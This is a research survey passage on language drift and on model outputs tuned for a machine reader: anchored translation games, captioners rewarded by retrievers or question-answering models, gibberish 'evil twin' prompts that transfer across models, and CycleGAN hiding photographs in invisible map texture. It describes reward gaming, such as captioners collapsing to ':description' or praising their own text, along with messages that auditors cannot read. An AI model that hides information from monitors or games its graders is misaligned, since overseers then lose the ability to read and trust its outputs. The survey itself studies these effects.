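Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, returned to the translation game with a method that needs neither photographs nor a separate fluency model. It repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current producer and consumer. The copies are the teachers and the originals are the students.
2. Train the two teachers together for 4,000 steps on the German reward alone, which improves their translations and lets their English start to drift.
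3. Use the teacher producer to translate French captions into English.
4. Train the student producer to imitate these translations, for only 200 steps.
5. Train the student consumer for 300 steps to work with the student producer, then start again.

The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. A learner with limited exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so a short imitation phase should pass on better translation but lose the teacher's odd habits. Lu and colleagues checked this by scoring the teacher's and student's English with a language model, which assigned a higher probability to the student's in most cycles.

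| Method | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No training on captions | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Consumer only, producer fixed | 29.39 | 22.02 |
| Both models, no anchor | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Both, with continued practice on human translations | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

Supervised self-play adds the original training on human French–English translations to every step of the reward training. When Lu and colleagues gave this added training five times the weight, the English BLEU score rose to 30.84 and the German score fell to 24.64. Seeded iterated learning had the highest German score without lowering the English score.

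The cycle had to keep running to have this effect. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and continued with the reward alone, the English score fell sharply while the German kept improving. The cycle also did not remove all errors of meaning. For a man climbing a rock wall, the producer wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". An automatic test that matched messages to photographs was correct 21.7 percent of the time, about the same as before the training. In an evaluation with 22 people, participants clearly preferred the new English to the unanchored English, but any difference from the starting model's English could have been due to chance.

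Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported in a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, that supervised self-play can collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning leaves the model worse at predicting human-written text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Resets, and a milder replication

*Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, a 2022 workshop paper by Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, reports a rerun of the translation game in which the unanchored producer drifted much less than in the earlier studies and still translated fairly well. Seeded iterated learning did not work well in this version. This kind of training therefore does not always make the English collapse to 12 or 14 points, and the outcome depends on details such as how well the models knew their languages beforehand.

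Their own anchor is a KL penalty that compares the producer with a moving average of its recent versions, rather than with the starting model as is usual. This limits sudden changes but allows gradual ones. It gave the best combined English and German scores in their tests.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested the trained consumers on English captions written by people. All of them still translated the captions well, including the one whose partner had drifted. A consumer can evidently learn a partner's odd usage and still translate ordinary English, so an auditor who tests only on ordinary English could miss the private convention.

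The group's later method, Elastic Reset, periodically returns the model towards its starting point. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) train the model for reward as usual while keeping a slowly changing average of its weights. At intervals they replace the model with this average, which has moved less far from the start, and then reset the average to the original model. When training resumes, the model quickly recovers its reward. The method outperformed earlier ones on the translation game and on a task that rewards positive film reviews. It also improved a chatbot for technical questions built on the language model LLaMA-7B.

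### What carried over to large language models

Two of these anchors, the KL penalty towards the starting model and continued training on human text, became common practice. When OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on human feedback in 2022, it continued the original text-prediction training alongside training on the reward. The image score is harder to apply elsewhere, because a paragraph of reasoning or a meeting summary usually has no photograph to compare it with.

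Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that supervised training on a fixed set of examples puts a finite limit on how far a model can drift from human language, whereas rewarding only correct final answers sets no limit. This helps explain why practice on human text works. The proof concerns how much drift each objective allows, and a given model may drift very little under either.

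Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. This is compatible with the translation game, where anchored systems scored better, because the unanchored models there never came near their theoretical maximum. The theorem also doesn't establish that better reasoning must become harder to read, because its measure of drift covers a model's answers as well as its reasoning. If people often get a hard question wrong, a model that never gives the wrong answer counts as far from human language, however clearly it writes.

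The 2019 experiments don't show how far a modern language model would drift. Their models had a single layer of 256 units in each half and learned English from a collection of talks. A model trained on billions of sentences starts with a much firmer grasp of English, so it may drift less. Noukhovitch and colleagues found similar results with somewhat larger networks, but still in the translation game. Captions are also easy to express in English, so the game can't show what happens when a task is hard to put into words or the model doesn't yet know how to solve it.

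Drift may depend more on the difficulty of the task than on the size of the model. Sullivan and Koller trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, once with human-written solutions and once with a reward for correct answers. They then had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For two models that could solve almost none of the problems at the start, the other models found the reasoning harder to follow after reward training than after training on human-written solutions. For the third, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. The evidence is limited to three small models and one set of problems, but it suggests that drift is more likely when training has to produce an ability the model lacked.

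## Captions that help a machine reader more than a person

In the translation game, training for reward pushed captions away from ordinary English. A caption can also suit a machine better than a person even if nobody trained or selected it for that machine. The clearest case is in *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022), which used image models that are now several generations old.

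### Ten near-identical video frames

Each test item paired one caption with ten frames from the same video scene, and the task was to find the frame the caption described. Neighbouring frames can look almost the same. The human captions came from an existing dataset, ImageCoDe. Its writers had seen all ten frames and described what set the target frame apart, for example that a blue backpack was hardly visible. The machine captions came from ClipCap, a captioning model that saw only the target frame.

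The machine reader, or retriever, was CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It converts the caption and each frame into lists of numbers and picks the frame whose list best matches the caption's. Over 1,872 items, the retriever found the right frame 27.9 percent of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4 percent with the human ones, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. A retriever that other researchers had adapted and trained for this task had reached 22.3 percent with human captions.

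Dessì and colleagues then gave the task to 36 crowd workers, using all 522 items that the retriever had solved with machine captions and 522 that it had failed.

| Reader | With human captions | With machine captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| Retriever | 16.3% | 50.0% |

The 50.0 percent results from how the researchers chose the items, so the retriever's 27.9 percent on the full set is the fairer figure to compare with people's 12.8 percent. The gap is still about 15 points. Three of the researchers scored 52, 56 and 76 percent on the task with human captions, so carelessness doesn't explain the low human scores.

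People understandably failed with the machine captions, since ClipCap had no information about the other nine frames. Its captions were short, generic and often wrong, such as "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it". The retriever's success is harder to explain. It might have used the captions only to rule out the most distant frames, so Dessì and colleagues repeated the test with just the target and its two nearest neighbours. The retriever still scored 48.7 percent, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. In 94 percent of 678 cases where ClipCap captioned frames that were adjacent or one apart, it wrote at least two different captions. The retriever may therefore have distinguished the frames by small changes of wording that look meaningless to a person, but the study did not establish this.

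ClipCap had learned to imitate human captions, the retriever had been trained separately, and nobody had selected the captions to suit it. But both models used an image encoder from CLIP, the part that turns a picture into numbers. If ClipCap's encoder wrongly registers something in a frame as dog-like, ClipCap may write "dog", and a retriever with a similar encoder may match that word to the same frame because it makes the same mistake. Dessì and colleagues list the shared encoder, the single dataset and the single pair of models as limits on their result. They did not find out how the retriever succeeded.

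### A captioner trained for a retriever

A year later, an overlapping group trained the captioner to help the retriever. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, had ClipCap describe a photograph and a frozen CLIP retriever look for it among 100. If $s(m,i)$ is the retriever's score for how well caption $m$ matches image $i$, the reward for a caption of target $t$ is the log-probability that the retriever gives to the target:

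$$R = \log \frac{e^{s(m,t)}}{\sum_{i} e^{s(m,i)}}$$

The sum runs over all 100 images. The reward depends only on the differences between scores. With two images, scores of 3 for the target and 2 for the other give the target a probability of 73 percent, and so do scores of 1 and 0. A caption that fits the target badly can therefore earn as much as an accurate one if it fits the other images even worse. The reward did not measure fluency or similarity to human captions, and the training used no human captions.

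The English nevertheless stayed fluent. The *Appendix for Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) reports no problems with repetition or broken grammar, and attributes this to starting from a fluent model. The frozen retriever and very small training steps probably helped too.

One version of the captioner was trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images paired with alt-text, the short text attached to pictures on web pages. After the reward training, the retriever using its captions picked the right web image out of 100 in 94.4 percent of cases, up from 82.5 percent. With the human-written alt-text, it did so in 81.6 percent. The captions' BLEU score against that alt-text fell from 7.3 to 3.9, but the same captioner's score rose from 8.5 to 14.0 on COCO, a set of photographs with descriptions written for the purpose. The training moved the captions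 away from the style of alt-text and closer to plain description.

The captions trained for the retriever also helped people. The researchers built 500 sets of ten similar-looking web images and asked crowd workers to find the one that a caption described. They succeeded 36.2 percent of the time with the original captioner's text, 42.8 percent with the alt-text and 47.6 percent with the retriever-trained captions. With 500 sets, the lead over the alt-text is uncertain, but the gain over the original captioner is too large to be chance.

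It is easy to write better captions than alt-text, which often makes sense only on its original page. For one image, the alt-text was "digital art selected for the #", while the trained captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The captioner's most characteristic adjectives described colours and other visible qualities, which help both a person and a retriever.

The study did not measure whether the captions were true. In one example, the trained captioner wrongly described a cartoon avatar as a bird, but it also mentioned a pink nose, which led a person to the right picture. The study also did not give people the trained captioner's captions for the near-identical video frames, where the earlier gap between people and the retriever had appeared. The retriever did better on such images after the training, but it is unknown whether people would have too.

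### How much shared parts explain

Dessì and colleagues repeated the training with BLIP, a captioner that has no CLIP encoder, to test whether the benefit depended on a shared encoder. The same appendix gives the retriever's accuracy on ImageCoDe, this time on both video frames and other similar images, where chance is again 10 percent.

| Source of captions | CLIP encoder in captioner | Before reward training | After |
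|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, trained on COCO | Yes | 28.7% | 34.0% |
| ClipCap, trained on alt-text | Yes | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| BLIP | No | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| People | – | 22.3% | – |

Before any reward training, the retriever scored 1.7 points higher with BLIP's captions than with human captions, and 4.5 and 6.4 points higher with captions from the two ClipCap versions. BLIP is the better captioner by the usual measures. On Flickr photographs, which neither model had been trained to caption, its BLEU score was 27.2, compared with 17.2 for the COCO version of ClipCap. ClipCap's captions helped the retriever more even so, and its encoder is similar to the retriever's, which suggests that shared components caused much of the machine captions' advantage.

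Reward training also helped BLIP less on this test, but the comparison is uneven because BLIP received about 1,200 updates and the COCO version of ClipCap about 24,000. On the easier task of finding a Flickr photograph among 100, BLIP's captions improved the retriever's accuracy from 75.1 to 80.8 percent. This result supports Dessì and colleagues' conclusion that a common encoder cannot be the only reason the training works, but the encoder may still have affected the 2022 result. A direct test would give people and several unrelated retrievers the same captions for the same frames.

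Related models can also share a developer or training data. This may be why the sentences Xu and colleagues selected for GPT-2 kept more of their benefit with a larger GPT-2 than with another developer's model.

### Rewarding a caption for the questions it answers

A retriever compares a caption with images it can see. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, replaced it with a language model that cannot see images at all and has to work from the words alone. Their method has five steps:

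1. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes multiple-choice questions about each image.
2. A smaller one tries each question with and without the image. The researchers keep only questions that it answers correctly with the image and wrongly without it, which left about 75,000 images.
3. The captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, writes several captions for an image without seeing the questions.
4. A frozen text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, answers questions from each caption. The options appear in a new random order each time, because the model tends to favour certain positions.
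5. The share of correct answers is the caption's reward in policy-gradient training with a KL penalty.

For $N$ randomly drawn questions $q_k$ with correct answers $a_k$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(m, q_k) = a_k\right]$$

where $C(m,q_k)$ is the text model's answer from caption $m$, and the bracket counts 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If a question asks for the colour of a frisbee, a caption that mentions a "red frisbee" lets the model answer it.

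The average score of a text model that read only the captions rose from 39.9 to 48.3 across eleven sets of questions about images, matching its score with captions from the 72-billion-parameter model. The largest gain, from 40.2 to 64.8, was on infographics, where much of the work is copying out text and figures. These results are weak evidence of transfer, because the text model in the evaluation was a fine-tuned version of the one that had supplied the reward.

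Xing and colleagues also trained new vision-language models on the captions. Over twelve benchmarks, these models scored on average 2.0 and 2.8 points higher than models trained on two existing sets of captions for the same images. The captions evidently contained information that other networks could use. But a network trained on a million captions can learn their peculiarities, so this is weaker evidence that a reader could use a single caption seen for the first time. The main evaluations included no human readers.

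The researchers also tried the more obvious reward, a grade from a vision-language model. One grader gave higher scores to short captions, and the captioner's output shrank to just ":description". Another gave higher scores to long ones, and the captioner added passages unrelated to the image. Counting correct answers avoided both failures, but it also encouraged longer captions.

### Longer captions and false details

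The captioner has no access to the questions in advance, so each extra detail may help answer one. A false detail is penalized only if it leads to a wrong answer. The follow-up paper, *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), found that unless training limited their growth, captions kept getting longer until more than 30 percent exceeded the maximum length and were cut off.

They added a length term to the reward. A caption of up to 2,048 tokens gets the full length reward, and one of 3,072 or more gets none. The reward falls linearly in between, so a caption of 2,560 tokens gets half. Caption length then stabilized, and the captions were about as useful to the text model as the longer ones. The limit is still generous, since 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words.

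Yang and colleagues extended the method to video and used a language model to score the new captions against detailed reference descriptions. On three tests, recall, the share of the reference's details that the caption covers, rose by 12 to 25 points. Precision, the share of the caption's details that the reference supports, fell by 7 to 11 points. On Dream-1K, one of the three tests, the share of unsupported details grew from 10.6 to 17.7 percent. Some unsupported details were true but missing from the reference and others were errors, but the study doesn't separate the two.

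For still images, the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues report that the reward raised a factuality score from 79.3 to 80.5. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split captions into single statements and had a model check each one against the image. The CapRL captioner scored 66.9, below the 67.8 of the model it had started from. Both changes are about a point, and the tests used different images and scoring methods. Tang and colleagues tracked a training run in which correctness fell markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising.

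To fix this, they add a second reward, which measures correctness. The system breaks each caption into up to five statements, and a vision-language model scores how well the image supports each one. This resembles the image score in the translation game, but it applies to separate statements rather than to the whole caption.

Tang and colleagues trained captioners with each reward alone and with both. The table gives results for OCRBench, a set of images containing text.

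| Reward | Questions answered from the caption | Correctness of statements |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Answered questions only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

A captioner rewarded only for correctness can do well by leaving things out, which fits its low score on the questions. Rewarding it only for answered questions lowered correctness here by less than half a point and raised it by 1.3 points on a set of charts, so this reward doesn't always make captions less accurate.

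The correctness check has a weakness because the captioner started as Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model that checked the statements during training. If that model misreads an image, the captioner may write the error and the checker may approve it.

None of these scores came from people. The closest evidence about human readers comes from a test in which a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose between pairs of captions. Earlier work had found that rankings from this format agree closely with human preferences. The CapRL captioner scored 17.6 and its starting model scored −6.9, where zero means level with the captions they competed against. People might therefore prefer the CapRL captions, but that wouldn't show that people could use them to answer questions correctly.

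### Stating a fact or making a match

In *LineupRL*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of reward on time series, sequences of measurements such as river flow or electricity demand. The captioner sees a line chart. In their own method, a frozen language model reads the caption and four series printed as numbers, and must pick the one the caption describes. It does this four times, with the true series in a different position each time, and the reward is proportional to the share of correct picks.

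They trained three captioners from the same starting model and based each reward on the same frozen reader, Qwen2.5-14B. Two other language models, not used in training, then did the picking, where chance is 25 percent. An auditor can also swap in readers that were not used in training. The table also gives the share of reference captions that a separate model judged to follow from the generated caption. Each cell shows results for two benchmarks, BEDTime and CaTS-Bench.

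| Reward | Right series picked | Reference captions implied |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.0%, 75.1% | 29.6%, 35.2% |
| Answered questions | 44.8%, 59.9% | 28.6%, 29.9% |
| Grade from a model | 54.4%, 69.4% | 11.8%, 3.3% |
| Picking the series | 70.9%, 88.6% | 40.0%, 61.1% |

Training captions for one reader also helped two others, so the captions were not useful only to Qwen2.5-14B. The poor result for answered questions reflects the questions more than the principle. Only 28 percent of the questions that a vision-language model wrote about the charts passed a check against the actual numbers, and most of those were only about when the highest or lowest value occurred. The captioner trained on a model's grades learned to praise its own text as precise and complete.

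How much a caption must say to earn a matching reward depends on the wrong options. When Zhang and colleagues drew the other three series at random, the reader picked correctly almost every time during training, but the captions were worse because a rough statement of the level was enough to rule out the alternatives. When the alternatives had a similar average, spread and range, the captioner had to describe the shape of the curve. Harder alternatives did not help in the same way when the reader was CLIP. Dessì and colleagues found that adding ten similar images to each training set of 100 lowered the captions' BLEU score on COCO from 32.3 to 29.2 and improved retrieval little or not at all. They suspect that the captioner had begun to fit the quirks of the frozen retriever.

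This difference may be due to the kind of reader. CLIP reduces a caption to one list of numbers, and a false word can improve the match if it shifts that list in the right direction. A language model that compares "drops to about 16 by time step 6" with printed values is more likely to be misled by a false number. Even so, Zhang and colleagues warn that their reward does not guarantee a fully correct caption, because the reader can pick the right series despite some errors.

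Rewarding a captioner when a reader answers questions correctly ties the caption's words more closely to facts. If a captioner wrote "punk" for "child", as one translation model did, a frozen text-only reader asked who is sitting on the rock would probably choose the wrong option, because it has no picture from which to guess what the captioner meant. The reward protects only the facts that the questions ask about, and a false statement can still earn it if the reader uses a word loosely, as in the invented example of the "failed" bearings.

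Captions rewarded for answering questions may therefore serve people better than captions rewarded for a match. The human evidence, from the crowd workers who searched for web images in 2023, covers only captions rewarded for a match. Even an accurate caption can serve a person poorly, because they may not find the one fact they need in 1,500 words of description.

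## Prompts and search queries tuned to another model

A caption describes an image for the next model. A prompt gives the next model an instruction, and developers can tune its wording against a fixed model in four steps:

1. Propose a wording, either from scratch or by changing an earlier one.
2. Run the model with that wording on a set of examples.
3. Score the outputs.
4. Use the scores to decide what to propose next, and repeat.

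Here the intermediate output is a prompt, and the downstream model's weights stay fixed. Methods differ most in how they produce the prompt. Some assemble it token by token, while others have a language model rewrite it in prose, and this choice largely determines whether a person can read the result.

### Searching token by token

In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token prompts, so they used reinforcement learning to guide the search.

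In one task, the frozen model RoBERTa-large sorted film reviews into positive and negative. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so its input was a review, then the prompt, then a blank. Its verdict was whichever of "great" and "terrible" it considered more probable there. The reward was based on the gap between the probabilities of the right word $c$ and the wrong word $c'$:

$$\text{Gap} = P(c) - P(c')$$

Deng and colleagues based the reward on the gap between the probability of the correct word and that of the incorrect one, multiplying it by 200 when the model's verdict was right and by 180 when it was wrong. Suppose a prompt makes the model give "great" a probability of 0.6 and "terrible" 0.2, whatever the review. The reward is 80 for each positive review and −72 for each negative one, so pushing every verdict the same way gains almost nothing.

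The five-token prompts reached 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 82.8 percent for a standard human template ("It was") and 89.0 percent for written instructions. Many learned prompts were gibberish, including "imentariesariesaryary", which reached 80 percent at sorting news articles. Others contained sensible words, such as "Absolutely", which often appeared in prompts for film reviews. When the researchers used that word alone as the prompt, RoBERTa-large scored 91.7 percent.

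They also moved two-token prompts between models. The table gives accuracy on film reviews, where chance is 50 percent.

| Prompts learned on | Used by RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 88.2 | 89.9 | 75.4 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | 90.7 | 75.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 80.9 | 86.7 | 80.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.0 | 87.8 | 69.6 | 88.1 |

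Each of these models did best with its own prompts, but much of the effect carried over to other models. RoBERTa-large did better with prompts learned on GPT-2 large than with the human template, although the two models have different designs. Prompts generally transferred better from small models to large ones than from large to small.

Some of the two-token prompts may have been sensible words like "Absolutely", so these figures don't establish whether gibberish transfers. A second task, rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, used five-token prompts such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". All the transferred prompts did better than random tokens, but on the larger GPT-2 models, human-written prompts generally did better than transferred ones.

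### Unreadable text that many models understand

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for garbled prompts that have the same effect as readable ones. They gave an ordinary prompt to the chat model Vicuna-7B, collected 100 of its outputs, and searched for another prompt that made those outputs as probable as possible. The search repeatedly swapped one token, using the model's gradients to pick promising replacements. They measured the remaining difference between the two prompts as the KL divergence between their output distributions.

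For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a difference of 4.4. When asked to guess the prompt from the same 100 outputs, GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a difference of 16.3. The garbled string therefore reproduced the model's behaviour more closely than GPT-4's question did.

The twins also worked on models that had played no part in the search. GPT-4 rated how well each model's responses answered the original prompts, and gave the top rating to 71 of 100 twins on Vicuna-7B itself, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. In a separate test with Pythia models of different sizes, twins transferred better from large models to small ones than from small to large. Deng and colleagues found the opposite, so neither direction is a general rule.

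In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did the same with facts instead of instructions. They shuffled the words of a passage, inserted exclamation marks, and then swapped tokens to make two 7-billion-parameter models more likely to translate the string back into the original. A problem about a girl collecting starfish became a string that began "lEach and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly". Other models then answered ordinary questions about the garbled passages.

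| Model and task | Original text | Shuffled text | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, invented facts | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, easy mathematics | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Average of five models, invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Average of five models, easy mathematics | 88% | 27% | 54% |

None of these five models took part in the search. The gain over shuffled text shows that the search added something the models could use beyond jumbled keywords. On the mathematics, where the relations between words matter more, the models still lost over a third of the original accuracy.

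Duan and colleagues found that the models relied mainly on words the garbled strings retained from the original passage and largely ignored the rest. As the models read the question, their internal representation of the garbled passage moved closer to their representation of the original. When the researchers barred the original words from the search, the results were much worse.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B. They could shorten 73 percent of the prompts without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords loosely related to the output. The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the continuation. For example, one prompt contained the word "critics" and ended with an opening quotation mark, and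 the model continued with a line from a film review. The four researchers could largely pick out the important tokens when they saw a prompt and its output together. It would be harder to predict the output from the prompt alone, as an auditor might need to.

Such text is hard for people to read, but it works across models from different developers. ClipCap's captions, by contrast, may have helped a retriever because the two models shared an encoder. An auditor who tests one of these strings on a second model would find that it works, and could wrongly conclude that a person would understand it too.

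A downstream model can become better at reading garbled messages by training on them. Duan and colleagues trained four models on garbled mathematics problems with normal answers. On new garbled problems, the models averaged 31.8 percent, compared with 20.6 percent after training on the same problems in plain English. These transfer results cover models up to GPT-4o, and later models may respond differently.

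### Requests rewritten for an image generator

Readable wording can also suit one particular consumer. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained Promptist, a version of GPT-2 that rewrites a person's request for the image generator Stable Diffusion. It first learned to imitate prompts from a website where users share them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for how much more attractive the images became, according to a model trained on human ratings, plus a relevance term:

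$$\min(20\,s - 5.6,\; 0)$$

Here $s$ is CLIP's score for how well the image matches the person's original request. The term is zero when $s$ is 0.28 or above, and it subtracts 0.4 when $s$ is 0.26. A KL penalty kept the rewriter close to the version that had imitated human prompts.

Promptist kept the sentence "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" and added "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation". Greg Rutkowski is a fantasy illustrator, and ArtStation is a site where artists show their work. The table gives average scores on requests from real users.

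| Prompt | Attractiveness | Match with the request |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Written by people for the generator | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Promptist, imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist, with reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Most of the gain came from imitation, so people had already found much of this vocabulary by trial and error. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) cites a study of such users that listed "quality boosters" and "magic terms" among their additions. Three human judges generally preferred images from Promptist's prompts to those from the plain requests.

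A person can read the added words, but they don't describe what the user asked for. Rutkowski's name, for example, serves mainly to steer the generator towards a polished style. Hao and colleagues note that prompts written for one version of a generator often fail on another, and that their training prompts favoured artwork over realistic photographs. Long rewrites also sometimes produced attractive but misleading images. The relevance term limits this by comparing the image with the original request, so a rewriter that turned the rabbit into a castle would lose reward.

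### Queries trained on what they retrieve

A search query can be scored by the documents it retrieves. In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to search PubMed, a database of medical research. Each task described a patient group, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. The reward increased with recall, the share of known relevant papers that appeared in the first 3,000 results, and also depended on whether the output followed the required format.

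Recall was 10.4 percent with the original description as the query, 17.6 percent with queries from GPT-4o, and 65.1 percent with queries from the trained model. The best earlier system, which learned to imitate reference queries, reached 24.7 percent. On a database of clinical trials, training raised recall from 6.1 to 63.2 percent.

The PubMed queries were Boolean expressions, which combine terms with operators such as AND and OR. An invented example, for a study of pain relief after childbirth, is *(perineal trauma OR episiotomy) AND (rectal analgesia OR suppository)*. A medical librarian could read this query and predict roughly what it would find. The developers asked for this format, and training can't change the operators' meaning, which is public and fixed by the search engine. The same holds for the SQL database queries that Jiang and colleagues trained, because the database rejects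 anything that breaks SQL's rules.

Queries that follow a fixed grammar can still be odd. The model normally wrote some reasoning before each query. When the researchers trained it without that step, its queries became longer and more repetitive (one repeated "ovarian atrophy" many times). These stranger queries were also less successful, with recall reaching only 51.9 percent. Long queries had earned rewards early in training, and the model kept expanding them instead of finding a better strategy.

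On trivia questions, the model learned to put likely answers into its queries. Asked who wrote the music for a film, it might add a composer's name from memory. Jiang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the queries for correct answers that the question did not supply. In the main text, they report finding such answers in 42 percent of queries for the trivia dataset TriviaQA, but in an appendix they give the figure as 57 percent. Removing these answers made the search clearly worse.

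Such a query is readable but does more than restate the question, and someone reading the log could mistake a guess for an established fact. The count includes only names that matched an accepted answer, so it leaves out wrong guesses, which could steer the search towards pages about the wrong person.

The search system also affects which wording works. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, the retriever BGE scored 82.5 for ranking quality with the original claims. The score fell to 75.8 with rewrites by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rose to 84.1 with rewrites by the trained model. BGE had been trained on FEVER, and Jiang and colleagues think that other models' rewrites differed from the phrasing it had learned. A query that looks more informative to a person can therefore work less well for a particular retriever. Testing queries trained for one retriever on several others would show how specific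 their wording is to that retriever.

### Prompts rewritten in prose

*GEPA* (2025) describes an optimiser that revises prompts using written criticism instead of token swaps. A language model reads a record of the system's attempts, including its reasoning and tool results, writes down what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt for the optimiser to test. The optimiser keeps prompts with different strengths and combines their lessons. GEPA beat the leading earlier prompt optimiser by 12 percentage points on a 2025 mathematics competition, and it also outperformed reinforcement learning that had used 24,000 trial runs.

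A language-model optimiser tends to produce readable prompts because of how it proposes them, even though the score does not reward readability. At each step, the model is asked to explain a failure and revise the instruction, and it almost always writes the revision in prose. A token search can reach any string, so it will keep gibberish that scores slightly higher.

Requiring a token search to produce fluent prompts seems to make the prompts less effective. Deng and colleagues restricted each token to the 20 most likely next tokens under GPT-2, which produced prompts such as "I love my life (". On the task of reversing a review's sentiment, the combined score for content, style and fluency of the output fell from about 61 to 47. Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their search, and the more fluent twin was the closer match for only 30 of 100 prompts. Restricting the vocabulary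 to common English word pieces did no measurable harm in their tests, but it removed only strange characters and didn't produce proper sentences.

Readable prompts can score nearly as well as learned ones. One of the three human-written prompts that Deng and colleagues tried, a full sentence asking for a more positive or negative rewrite, scored 62.3, while the best learned prompt scored 62.8. The fluent search was limited to five tokens, too few for a clear instruction, and moved one token at a time. Its low score probably reflects these limits more than any disadvantage of plain English. Models have also become much better at following instructions since 2022, which makes ordinary prose more effective. Rakotonirina and colleagues consider the original use of garbled prompts for everyday tasks "somewhat obsolete". Their remaining concern is misuse, since attackers can use such strings to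 get past a model's safety training.

Prose prompts can still contain rules that suit only the test. For example, answers in the mathematics competition are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an optimiser could add the instruction "always give a whole number", which would raise the score there but cause errors elsewhere. A person can at least find that instruction and remove it. However, the messages that models write under a prose prompt can be unreadable on their own, as in Anand and colleagues' game.

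## Images and explanations from which a second network must rebuild the original

A prompt or query works if the next model completes its task. In some systems, that task is to rebuild the first model's input from its message, which must look like something natural, such as a street map or a paragraph of English. The reward then depends on how much information about the input reaches the second model, and the first model can put that information anywhere the second can find it.

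### Photographs hidden in street maps

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports an early example in CycleGAN, then a new image-translation method. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The researchers trained two networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps, without pairing each photograph with its map. One network, $F$, turned photographs into maps, and the other, $G$, turned maps into photographs.

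The training combined two kinds of penalty. The adversarial loss concerned appearance. A separate network, the discriminator, learned to tell real maps from generated ones, and $F$ incurred a penalty when the discriminator recognised its maps as generated. Another discriminator did the same for photographs. The cycle-consistency loss concerned content, and measured how much an image changed on a round trip through both networks. For a photograph $x$ and a map $y$, it was

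$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

The designers hoped that $F$ would have to draw the right streets and buildings for $G$ to rebuild the photograph. But a street map has no symbols for some details in a photograph, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Many photographs therefore share the same correct map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information for $G$ to rebuild the original.

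The rebuilt photographs were nevertheless almost identical to the originals. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the map, a fine texture became visible in areas that had looked empty. $F$ had stored the missing details in a high-frequency signal made up of tiny differences between neighbouring pixels.

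To study the signal, they added random noise to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise with a standard deviation of three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, changed the photographs almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine texture rather than the broad shapes a person sees in the map.

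In another test, they made two copies of a photograph, each with a tree added at a different place in a grass field, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of these changes to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended partly on the map that contained it.

### The link to adversarial examples

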